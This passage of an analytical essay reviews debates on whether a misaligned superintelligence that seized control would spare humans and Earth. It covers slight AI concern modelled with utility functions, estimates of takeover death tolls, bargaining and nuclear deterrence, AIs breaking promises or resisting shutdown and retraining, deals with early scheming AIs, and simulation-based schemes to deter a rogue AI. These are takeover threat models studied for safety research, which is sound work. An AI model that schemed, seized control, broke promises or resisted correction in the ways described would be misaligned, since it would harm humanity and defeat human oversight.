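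Let x be the share of its resources that it gives to humans, so that it keeps 1 − x. In the simplest case, it values both uses in proportion to the resources they get, but values its own use slightly more:

U = 1.01(1 − x) + x

Every unit of resources the superintelligence gives humans makes it slightly worse off, so its best choice is to give them nothing (x = 0), even though it values their use of resources 99 percent as much as its own.

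Now suppose it maximises this instead:

U = (1 − e) ln(1 − x) + e ln(x)

At the best choice, the superintelligence gains as much as it loses by giving humans slightly more, so e/x = (1 − e)/(1 − x). This gives x = e, so humans get exactly the share e. If e is a billionth and the total is the Sun's output, they get 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is about twice the sunlight Earth receives, so Earth keeps its light. A superintelligence can therefore give humans enough while caring about them a billionth as much as about itself, even though another could care about them nearly as much as about itself and give them nothing.

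The logarithm makes the difference because it has steeply diminishing returns, so the first watt that humans receive matters far more than the last. An AI made up of competing preferences might follow the logarithmic formula if those preferences bargained. In a standard model of bargaining, the parties maximise the product of what each gets, raised to the power of its bargaining weight. Taking logarithms turns that product into the formula above, so a preference with a billionth of the weight gets a billionth of the resources. If the AI instead adds up how well its preferences do, as in the first formula, the preference with the largest weight gets all the resources.

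The logarithm is too extreme to take literally because ln(0) is minus infinity. An agent with that formula would do anything to stop the human share from reaching zero, which is much more than slight concern. Replacing ln(x) with ln(x + s) keeps the value finite at zero. Humans then get something only if s is smaller than roughly e, which means that a very small amount of resources must already satisfy much of the concern. A desire for humans to keep Earth fits this condition well because it can be fully satisfied, unlike a desire for as much happy human life as possible.

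A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research raised much the same problem in 2025. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than filling one percent of the pantry with apples. The commenter imagined that sparing Earth would lose the AI one galaxy, perhaps only a billionth of those it could reach. An AI that cared slightly about humans might still prefer the galaxy.

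A month's delay, for example, would lose a patient AI billions of stars, but well under a billionth of everything in reach. The AI would wait if it valued Earth as much as a billionth of everything it can reach, but not if it valued Earth only as much as a thousand stars.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, and that the taste for apples was only a slight preference. Some people who learn that they are much richer than they thought will still give away the same fraction of their wealth, while others will give a fixed amount and keep the rest. He predicts that AI would have the first kind of concern. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans just because they were using the matter first. But he doesn't think humans are like that,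 because even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

His definition answers the charge that he made an arithmetic mistake, but his argument now depends on how likely this sort of concern is. The commenter thought the definition described people and committees well but fit poorly with AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for achieving results. Greenblatt's example also doesn't quite show someone giving away a fraction. Most people who refused the galaxy would do so because they were unwilling to commit murder, not because they had calculated how much of the universe to give up. An AI similarly reluctant to kill might spare humans without being generous at all.

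Watching current AI systems behave kindly wouldn't settle this, because an AI that adds up its preferences and one that divides resources among them would both help people whenever helping was easy and nothing better was available. They would behave differently only when a much better use for the same resources appeared.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt estimates in his notes that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, and humanity would have about a 25 percent chance of going extinct. His count of deaths includes people whom an AI changes into someone very different without their consent, and people it uploads who would object on reflection.

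He starts with the industrial expansion that would kill everyone if the AIs didn't care. He thinks they are about 85 percent likely to have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either from their own concern or because some other party would reward them for it. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another or never get round to acting on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He raises this slightly to allow for motives above a thousandth, which he thinks are 30 percent likely, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

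He then adds deaths from AIs that actively want to kill or alter people, and from the takeover itself.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large fraction of people die, and smaller losses in other cases |
| AIs that want to kill or alter people | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

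Treating the three as independent gives a 22 or 23 percent chance of extinction, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which brings the expected death toll to around half of humanity.

Greenblatt's estimate relies more on trade than on the slight concern for humans that Christiano describes. In later comments, Greenblatt gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would supply a motive of that size, if the AIs cared about such trade and nobody else was offering more for a different outcome. Without trade, the same method would put the chance that a small motive exists and works at under 30 percent, down from about 70. He had also become more pessimistic about industrial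 expansion, and now thought it about 35 percent likely to kill most people or do something similarly bad to them.

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt, expects about 89 percent of people to die if AI takes over. He thinks AI would probably kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. He compares this to airliner crashes, which he says usually kill nobody, but kill everyone aboard in about half of the cases where anyone dies. If the oceans were about to boil, he argues, people would fight back desperately, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them as a threat. He also expects human defences to hold for a while and then fail all at once, as hospitals can during a pandemic.

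Levin's last reason is that an AI may not be rational enough to work out how few galaxies it would lose by sparing us. He says that when current systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona. A superintelligence might similarly have some sort of crisis and start killing people, even at great risk to itself.

His reasons support the split between few deaths and many better than they support the 89 percent figure. An AI strong enough to ignore resistance would have no need to exterminate people for resisting, and the airliner comparison gives no estimate of how often AI would cause the equivalent of a crash. The 89 percent also seems to depend on what he counts as a takeover. Across all futures, he gives a 29 percent chance of near-total extinction, an 8 percent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it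 kills fewer than 1 percent. If an average of half the population dies in the middle group, the average across the first two groups is 89 percent. An average over only those two groups would leave out every takeover in which AI killed fewer than 1 percent of people, and Greenblatt's estimate includes those.

### Concern that makes things worse

Christiano's point about messy preferences also applies to unpleasant ones. If training gives an AI many chances to want people to get what they want, it also gives the AI many chances to want something else from them. The commenter who compared peaches and apples suggested that an AI might want to make people as law-abiding as possible, or to create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. An AI that started out as an assistant might keep humans alive but make sure they always needed help.

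A preference about how humans should live could easily outweigh slight kindness, even if the AI had plenty of energy for both. An AI can give a billionth of its energy to one goal and the rest to another, but it can't both leave people alone and remake them. An indifferent superintelligence would probably kill people quickly as a side effect. One with a strong preference of this kind might keep them alive in conditions they hated and stop them from leaving.

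Christiano mentions that an AI might dislike humans, or might want Earth itself for a giant data centre. Greenblatt says an AI might also harm people to threaten another agent that cared about them, which he thinks would probably be worse for those people than death. But he considers active hostility unlikely, partly because he expects an AI that thought carefully about its goals to drop such a specific interest in the humans who happened to be alive.

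Reflection might also remove an AI's kindness to those same humans, as Habryka fears. Greenblatt could reply that respecting what existing people want is a more natural thing to care about than making them obedient, but that claim needs its own argument. People can't rely on reflection to remove an AI's unpleasant interests in them and leave the pleasant ones.

### Survival without power

Vladimir Nesov thinks humanity will most likely survive comfortably but never regain control. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that a superintelligence would have no use for humans, which removes one common reason for treating weaker creatures badly. Farm animals, for example, suffer as a side effect of people getting what they want from them. Wild species tend to die out when preserving them takes a lot of resources or is difficult, whereas a superintelligence could preserve humanity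 with very few resources.

If a superintelligence decided to keep humanity at all, Nesov sees no reason why it wouldn't do so as well as possible with the resources it had set aside. People could have excellent lives, but they could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because that would take far more matter and energy. This is more reassuring about exploitation than about the assistant that wants people to need it, because that AI still wants something from people even though it has no practical use for them either.

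Nesov's argument also depends on the AI caring slightly about us, so it isn't separate evidence that Christiano is right. He suggests that AIs trained on human writing might feel about us as humans would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them took few resources and was completely safe. If the AIs could stop their own values from drifting, this slight concern would last indefinitely.

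He thinks the worst danger would come earlier, before AIs had an overwhelming advantage. But the first AIs able to do research without human help might also be wary of building a superintelligence, since nobody would know how to make it share their goals. They could push for a long pause. One commenter thought this very unlikely, arguing that AIs would have no attachment to their current values and would welcome smarter successors with better ones. That argument seems hasty, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason not to build a successor with a different one, unless it already trusts the successor's judgement more than its own.

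The same commenter called Nesov's outcome fragile, because humanity would die out if the AIs valued humans slightly less and would share real power if they valued us slightly more. That is roughly true of an AI that adds up its preferences, since a small change in the weights can switch it from giving humans nothing to giving them everything. It isn't true of an AI that gives humans a share of the Sun's output, because any share from a billionth to a thousandth, a millionfold range, would leave people with enough light for Earth and hardly any power.

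Another commenter worried that an impatient superintelligence might destroy the biosphere to pursue its immediate goals. Nesov accepted that his argument fails if the superintelligence doesn't have at least minimal concern for humans, and that a stingy one might not even upload people first. It could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans until the new people had a society of their own. Although everyone who had asked to keep Earth would be dead, Nesov counts this as preserving the future of humanity, by which he means whatever develops out of our civilisation.

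## The view that humans could bargain for Earth

An AI that doesn't care about humans might still make a deal with them. People buy bread from bakers they have never met, and a superintelligence could similarly leave Earth alone in exchange for something it wanted. Humans might offer to work for it, or agree not to do damage they otherwise could. They might also help an AI while it was weak, if it promised to leave them Earth once it was strong.

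### Paying with work

People who expect humans to trade with superintelligences usually appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo described it in 1817. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
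| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 30 of each without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Time to get 30 of each with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but it could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Any exchange rate between those two figures benefits both countries, and here they trade at two buns per hotdog.

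In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein apply the same reasoning to AI. They think human work could stay valuable for longer than many people expect. Even if AIs became better at every job, their time might be so valuable that they would rather leave the less important jobs to people.

This could well be true without protecting Earth, because comparative advantage only shows that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking the other party's land. Trading with Sylvania saves Freedonia one hour out of 26. If Freedonia could take Sylvania's land without a fight and save two hours by using it, it would do better without the Sylvanians. Yudkowsky makes this point with horses, which people sent to glue factories after cars arrived. The horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer always worth the hay they ate.

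If humans kept the whole planet, they would keep about 22 megawatts of sunlight per person. If a superintelligence turned a fifth of that into electricity, it could run more than 4,000 of today's AI chips at about a kilowatt each. For humans to trade their work for Earth, the average person would have to be more useful to the superintelligence than all those chips, or whatever better machines it had by then. Yudkowsky says it would be rather odd if humans could produce more of what a superintelligence values from the same sunlight than it could itself.

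Even a superintelligence that wanted human workers wouldn't need to leave them Earth. It could make enough food to supply each person with about 100 watts and use the rest of the sunlight for something else. Katja Grace thinks people would hire ants for small jobs if ants could understand the offer. But hiring ants to clean a pipe wouldn't commit anyone to preserving the anthill.

Selling goods has the same problem. Yudkowsky returns to Arnault and imagines selling him a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Humans would need something that a superintelligence wanted and couldn't make or copy using fewer resources than it would give up by sparing Earth. Recorded knowledge doesn't qualify, since the superintelligence only has to copy the records once.

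### Threatening damage

Humans might also be able to bargain by offering not to fight. War is wasteful, so two sides that agree about who would probably win should usually both prefer a settlement. Several people argued in online debates in 2025 and 2026 that a misaligned AI with a good chance of defeating humanity would still rather negotiate, because a settlement would avoid the risk and destruction of a war.

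In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein sets out the standard model behind this idea, the one political scientist James Fearon developed in 1995. Two parties want the same resources. If they fight, each has some chance of getting all of them, minus what it loses in the fighting. If they settle, each gets a guaranteed share.

Let the whole pot be 1, let p be the AI's chance of winning and let c be what it would lose by fighting. An AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is exactly twice as good, expects p − c from a war. It gains from any settlement that leaves it with more than that, so the most humans can get is

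1 − p + c

Suppose humans have a 1 percent chance of defeating a takeover, and that fighting wouldn't otherwise hurt the AI. The AI would expect to get 99 percent of what is at stake by fighting, so it would gain from any deal that gives humans less than 1 percent. If the Sun's output is at stake, 1 percent of it is about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even if humans had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the AI would be willing to concede over 2,000 times Earth's sunlight.

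An AI in a hurry would be harder to persuade. If a month's delay would make it lose nearly 6 percent of everything, as in the earlier example, humans with a 1 percent chance of winning couldn't persuade it to leave them Earth unless the fighting would do it a lot of damage.

It helps humans that their request is satiable, since they want only Earth. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a society where most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a smaller group wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get almost everything they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could take very few resources to satisfy easily satiable views like the majority's. They see much less room for a deal between two groups who both want as much of the universe as they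 can get, because whatever one gains the other loses.

They discuss groups with different moral views in a fairly good future, not humans facing an AI that would rather have everything. But the comparison supports asking for Earth instead of half the galaxy. Humans could settle with an AI that had a 99 percent chance of beating them if they only wanted Earth, but not if they would fight for half the galaxy.

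Humans don't gain bargaining power by asking for little, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the result of bargaining depends on how much power each party has and what would happen if they failed to agree. If the AI would get everything without an agreement, it has nothing to gain from one.

That is roughly the situation when humans can no longer compel a superintelligence. This is why Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with about human-level power. He says models of war don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less and less by fighting as the gap in power grows. In the formula, p approaches 1 and c approaches 0.

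### Whether humans could threaten enough

Humans could try to increase c by preparing to destroy things the AI wants. For example, they could wire nuclear weapons to a dead man's switch, which would set them off if humans lost control. But critics of the negotiated settlement doubt that even all the world's nuclear weapons would do enough damage to an AI that had spread too widely for anyone to switch off.

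The world's nuclear weapons have a combined yield of very roughly 2,500 megatons, about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in a minute. Weapons can do far more damage than their energy suggests, but only to things they can reach. They would seriously threaten an AI with all its data centres on Earth, but hardly threaten one with factories in the asteroid belt.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt humans much more than the AI. A nuclear war could ruin the farmland and climate that humans were trying to keep, and machines need neither, so the AI might reasonably doubt that anyone would go through with it. A dead man's switch would remove some of that doubt, but it could go off by accident, and it would give the AI a strong reason to find and disable it before doing anything else.

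Humans would have the best chance of hurting an AI early on, which is also when it would most need Earth's resources. Farming uses about a third of the world's land, and even at the population density of Bangladesh, humanity would take up about 5 percent of it. A deal that gave humanity a ten-thousandth of today's land would leave everyone sharing an area about the size of Northern Ireland. Humans would therefore have to ask for a large share of the resources available at the time, even if it was a tiny share of what the AI expected to have later. They would need the AI to be patient enough to care mostly about the later total.

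Another drawback of threats is that AIs might make them too. An AI able to threaten people with something worse than extinction could get them to accept less than they would have got by fighting. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Finnveden (2025) advises against trying to threaten or punish AIs into behaving well, and fears that it would take humanity "down a very dark road". He would rather look for deals that benefit both sides.

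### Why an AI might break its promise

Suppose humans have a 1 percent chance of winning, and the AI agrees to leave them Earth if they stand down. They have that chance only while they keep their weapons and can resist, so standing down would give up their leverage. The AI could then take Earth at almost no risk.

Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, and says it can arise even without disarmament if one side is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose humans' chance of winning a war against an AI falls from 1 percent to one in a trillion over a year. The AI might have good reason to offer them Earth in January, but by December it would lose more by leaving them the planet's sunlight than it would risk by fighting them.

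The AI might also be worse off because nobody can trust it. If humans expect it to betray them, they may fight while they still have a 1 percent chance of winning, and the AI then loses the certainty it could have had by leaving them one small planet. It would benefit from being able to bind itself to the deal, but it may have no way to do so that humans can recognise.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI probably wouldn't keep its word out of honour. They think people evolved an instinctive dislike of cheating because a good reputation helps in the long run, and because that instinct was easier to evolve than the ability to calculate carefully which promises to keep. An AI could calculate when honesty was useful and cheat when it wasn't. The AI that makes the promise might be sincere, but the superintelligence it grows into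 might feel no more bound by it than adults do by promises they made at age four.

This leaves practical reasons for the AI to keep the deal, but Yudkowsky and Soares can't find one that would still apply after it had won. They consider a developer whose reckless competitor will build a superintelligence in two months, destroying humanity and the developer's AI, unless the developer lets its own AI grow first. Both sides would benefit from an honest deal. But the developer can't tell an AI that would keep its promise as a superintelligence from one that would break it, or from one that is mistaken about what it would do. The AI could offer tools for reading its mind, but it could design those tools to mislead their users.

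They compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. Buying makes sense only if the car is at least 80 percent likely to work. The fraction of his cars that work may not tell you how likely that is, because he can see whether you know anything about cars. If you don't, he may sell you a broken one, even though he is honest with mechanics.

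In theory, agents who can read each other's minds could get round the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners can each stay silent or inform on the other. If both stay silent, they get two years each, and if both inform, they get three. If only one informs, he gets one year and his partner gets four. Whatever the other does, each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by informing, so both inform and serve three years instead of two.

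Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, studied a version in which computer programs could read each other's code. Its researchers designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. A program that would betray FairBot can't exploit it, because FairBot won't find the proof it needs and so won't cooperate. Two superintelligences might be able to make deals in a similar way, but humans can't read an AI's mind well enough to know what it would do after becoming far more intelligent.

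Humans might reasonably accept a promise they couldn't verify. If fighting gives them a 1 percent chance of survival and they think there is a 5 percent chance that the AI will keep its word, they should probably take the deal. But a superintelligence could work out that they were desperate enough to take it whether or not it planned to keep its word. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI has no reason to reward people for trusting it if they would have trusted any AI in the same position.

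The argument is weaker against an AI that cares slightly about keeping promises. It would lose so little by sparing Earth that a very faint dislike of cheating might be enough, just as faint kindness might be. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even if training gave an AI something like honour, it would probably turn into a strange preference that didn't help humans. That is possible, but a promise gives the AI something fairly definite to care about. If it has agreed to leave humans Earth, it doesn't have to decide what would be good for them, as an AI that cared vaguely about them would.

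### Repeated dealings and legal rights

People who expect to meet again have a reason not to cheat each other. If the prisoners play many times, each can punish the other for informing by informing in the next round. A simple strategy called tit for tat, which is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move, does well against many opponents.

Repeated dealings stop giving either side a reason to cooperate in the last round, when nobody can retaliate afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence strong enough to ignore humans would know it was in the last round, as European powers did when they broke treaties with Native Americans and took their land.

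Salib and Goldstein propose preventing the last round from arriving. They argue that under today's laws, humans and capable AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI company owns its AIs and will want to shut down or retrain any whose goals turn out to be wrong. An AI that wants to achieve its goals therefore has reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down. Each side does best by defeating the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

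They think a peace treaty between the two sides would be unenforceable, because if one side destroyed the other, the victims couldn't sue. They instead want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI could then sell humans a cancer cure in exchange for computing power. No single contract would matter much, but billions of them could make peace more valuable than war. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish them with fines.

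This is a sensible proposal for the moderately powerful AIs that Salib and Goldstein have in mind. They need human customers and workers, and human courts can still enforce judgments against them. A superintelligence that humans can't compel could ignore the court. It would keep trading only if it gained more from human work than from using Earth's resources itself, including the 22 megawatts of sunlight per person. Being patient wouldn't make trade more attractive, because the benefits of trade and the sunlight it could take would both continue every year.

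Salib and Goldstein also explain why simply giving AIs a right not to be shut down probably wouldn't keep the peace. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs became more capable, and any gain to the AIs from it would be a loss to humans. The request to keep Earth looks much the same with the parties reversed, because humans would be asking a stronger party to leave them alone without giving it a continuing reason to do so.

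### Several superintelligences watching one another

A superintelligence that shared the world with other AIs might have to worry about its reputation. If they saw it break a promise to humans, they could refuse to deal with it. They might also want a general rule against taking weaker agents' property, since even the strongest AI could later be overtaken.

This would help if the AIs had to judge one another by past behaviour. But Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, and use them when bargaining with each other. If so, they could check a promise directly and wouldn't need to care how the other AI had treated humans. Similarly, a used-car salesman who cheats ordinary customers can still have a good reputation among mechanics if they can inspect his cars.

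The AIs could also agree on a rule that protects AIs but not humans, since a rule covering agents like themselves would give them the protection they want for their own future. Humans would benefit only if the AIs found it hard to define who was covered, or if there were so many kinds of AI that none could be sure it would still be covered later.

Humans would have a much better chance of keeping Earth if even one powerful AI wanted them to. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, at least among parties able to use them. Suppose 20 AIs are dividing the solar system equally and one of them cares a little about humans. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take less than one part in a hundred million of that AI's share. It could easily give the other 19 enough to get them to agree, and they would enforce the contract even though none of them cared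 about humans. Humans would need no bargaining power of their own, as long as one of the AIs cared about them.

An AI that cared about Earth could spare it using few resources, but would also be vulnerable to blackmail. Another AI could easily threaten to destroy the planet unless it received something in return. Forethought treats threats like this as a serious problem for any future in which groups with different values bargain, and doubts that all the groups would agree to a legal system that prevented such threats.

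### Deals made early

Humans have most to offer before a superintelligence exists. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an imaginary misaligned AI, CoCo-Q, that never finds a good enough opportunity to take over. Its developers don't discover its misalignment and get little useful safety work from it. In December 2028 they deploy its successor, CoCo-R, which can do all their AI research, and this eventually leads to a takeover. The paper suggests that a deal with CoCo-Q might have prevented the takeover.

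Humans might promise an AI computing power, or a share of the future, if it admits that it is misaligned or helps keep other AIs under control. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that for this to work, the AI would only need to "act like" it could make deals, whether or not it had feelings.

Finnveden thinks it would be very hard to dissuade a united group of AIs from a takeover by offering them resources, if they valued resources linearly. He imagines humans sincerely offering them half of all future resources. If humans have a 50 percent chance of keeping their word, and the AIs halve the offer's value again because they don't trust what humans show them, the offer is worth 12.5 percent of all future resources to the AIs. That might dissuade them from a takeover attempt with a 10 percent chance of working,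 but not from one with a 20 percent chance.

He is more optimistic about AIs with different goals, because they would have to trust each other as well. Suppose 20 such AIs have a 50 percent chance of taking over together, and each is equally likely to be the one that ends up in charge. Each then has a 2.5 percent chance of getting everything. If humans can credibly offer 3 percent to an AI that reports the plot, each AI would do better by reporting it.

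Some AIs might want so little that they would expect humans to give it to them anyway. Finnveden considers AIs that would be mostly satisfied with a millionth of the universe. If they helped prevent a takeover, he expects that at least one person in a thousand would want to repay them with at least a thousandth of their own resources, which adds up to a millionth of the total if those people have average wealth. A superintelligence might feel similarly grateful to humans who had helped it earlier. But Finnveden's argument relies on many people having power and some of them being generous, and a single superintelligence might have no generous part.

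AIs would have good reason to doubt human promises, because developers control most of what their AIs see and routinely lie to them in tests. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden describes this as a very vulnerable position for the AI, and therefore wants companies to adopt a public policy on when they will be honest with AIs and build a record of following it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* takes up his suggestion. If enough people discuss such a policy, future AIs might learn about it from their training data and have some grounds for believing it.

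Finnveden also roughly estimated how much such promises could achieve. He imagined a leading AI company promising 10 percent of its shares to pay AIs that helped it. He gave a 7.5 percent chance that this would win useful cooperation the company wouldn't otherwise have had, and thought such cooperation would reduce the chance of a takeover by about 17 percentage points. He then multiplied by 20 percent, because AIs might not be hiding bad goals, and by 55 percent, because humans might already have found out. The result is a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points in the chance of a takeover. He says he wouldn't take the numbers at face value, but thinks they are large enough to justify more work.

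None of this gives humans a way to bargain with a future superintelligence for Earth. If they helped an early AI in exchange for a promise to spare the planet, they would still have to trust whatever it became to keep that promise. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* accepts that weaker AIs may honour deals, particularly if their developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but predicts that they will stop doing so once they become superintelligent.

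A deal that both sides complete straight away avoids that problem. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can verify in the near term over ones that depend on long-term human promises. An early AI could receive computing power this week for showing its developers how to detect misalignment in its successor. If the method worked, the developers could refuse to deploy a misaligned successor and wouldn't have to ask it for Earth.

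## The view that simulations or distant civilisations give a reason to spare Earth

Once humans have lost control, they have little to offer a superintelligence, but a more powerful agent might have something it wants. If the AI can't rule out that such an agent is watching and would reward it for sparing Earth, it might leave Earth alone as a precaution, even if it doesn't care about humans.

A shop assistant who finds $20 on the floor may hand it in because the manager could have put it there as a test, even if a test seems unlikely. If losing his job would be as bad as losing $40,000, he should hand the money in when he thinks the chance of a test is more than one in 2,000. The argument about AI works the same way and depends on Earth being worth as little to a superintelligence as $20 is to the assistant.

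Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this view in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined two possible futures. In one, humans build a friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release an AI whose only goal is to calculate something to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn Earth into computers to do so. Nelson hoped to make the second AI doubt whether its world was real. If the friendly AI would simulate rogue AIs, a rogue AI could never be sure that it wasn't in a simulation. He thought the chance of deterring it was low, but not zero.

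*Things that could go wrong* (2007), a blog post about this kind of deterrence, warns that an AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or might not reason about probabilities in the required way. Another early objection was that a rogue AI could rewrite itself to ignore such threats before it looked at the outside world. Others then reworked Nelson's threat into a form of cooperation in which friendly and rogue AIs would each give up a little for the other.

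The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it anthropic capture. An AI is captured if it thinks it may be in a simulation and therefore behaves as it guesses the simulators would like. *Message to Any Future AI*, a text written for AIs to read, also uses Nelson's argument.

### Matolcsi's offer

David Matolcsi gave a much more detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He says the proposal involves no trick, despite the title. In his proposal, humans in worlds where AI goes well would give up resources so that humans survive in worlds where it goes badly.

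He starts by assuming that some human civilisation builds a superintelligence that shares its goals and comes to control a large part of the universe. The civilisation then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the civilisation could use real planets with fake stars around them.

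When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch whether it stops anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leaves people alone. It must also change its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do so before it is clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi lists what he would give it in return.

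| What the AI does in the simulation | What it gets outside |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans alive and free on Earth | 10 planets, less a deduction in proportion to how many people it killed |
| Also improves Earth in ways the people there accept | Up to 10 more planets |
| Leaves only some humans alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but keeps them running as uploads | 2 planets, if the uploads are conscious |
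| Harms humans unnecessarily, or tests whether it is in a simulation before it commits itself | At best, a server to run on |

If civilisations run such simulations, there will be more young AIs inside them than outside, and an AI that has just taken over will have to consider that it is probably in one. Take an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. It can change its code so that it can no longer harm the humans on Earth, then start taking over the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will gradually become confident that its world is real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much, but the change to its code will still prevent it from harming them.

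How much a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth matters, because the simulators have to give it more than they ask for. They could never obtain half the universe this way, since they would have to hand over more than half of their own.

### What the AI has to compare

Let q be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation of this kind, meaning how likely it thinks this is. Let r be the reward, and let c be what it would lose by sparing the real Earth, both as shares of everything it could otherwise have. If it values resources linearly, it spares Earth when

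q·r > (1 − q)·c

If the reward for sparing one planet is ten planets, this holds when q is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. With a larger reward, a much smaller credence would be enough. Suppose q is 0.001, r is a millionth and c is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, Earth's share of the Sun's light. The left side is then 10⁻⁹ and the right side is slightly under 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the AI spares Earth.

Only c comes from a calculation, which leaves out delay, while q and r are guesses. If either q or r were a tenth as large, the AI would take Earth. An impatient AI that lost nearly 6 percent of everything by waiting a month would also take it, because at a credence of 0.001 even a reward as large as everything it could otherwise have would not make up for the delay.

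Matolcsi accepts that delay could make the AI lose much more than ten planets. He estimates that in a year it would lose at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, allowing for aliens who might get to some of it first. He would promise such an AI more than it expected to lose, and thinks people could quite easily set aside a ten-millionth of their resources for this. If everyone now alive got an equal share of the universe, 80 people would own a hundred-millionth of it.

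### Whether the number of simulations matters

Soares argued in a 2022 essay that no decision theory would make a superintelligence generous to humans. An AI might cooperate with agents who reason as it does, but only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. Matolcsi agrees, and thinks the essay mostly refutes proposals weaker than his own, such as asking for half the universe or trying to fool the AI with simulations that people could run today.

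In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Soares objected that the number of simulations does no work. Suppose humans succeed in a share p of all worlds, and each successful civilisation runs N simulations that pay r each. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips in all worlds gains p·N·r by sparing Earth. N·r is just the total that each civilisation spends, which we can call f, so the AI spares Earth if

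p·f > (1 − p)·c

If a civilisation ran a trillion simulations instead of one, the AI would change its estimate of whether it was in a simulation. But the number of paperclips the AI could get would stay the same unless the civilisation also put more resources into rewards.

For an AI of this kind, the scheme is acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who can't communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Humans who succeed make paperclips because they predict that the AI would spare humans in the worlds where it won, and the AI spares humans because it predicts the paperclips. On Matolcsi's figures for a year's delay, the AI gains a ten-millionth where humans succeed and loses a hundred-millionth where it spares them, so humans would have to succeed in more than 9 percent of worlds for the trade to benefit the AI. If the AI lost only Earth's share of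 the sunlight, half a percent would be enough.

The other worlds might be real, since in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Some commenters thought the trade could work even without other branches if the AI used updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which world it was in. But an AI that cared only about its own world, and was sure that this world was real, would have no reason to make the trade.

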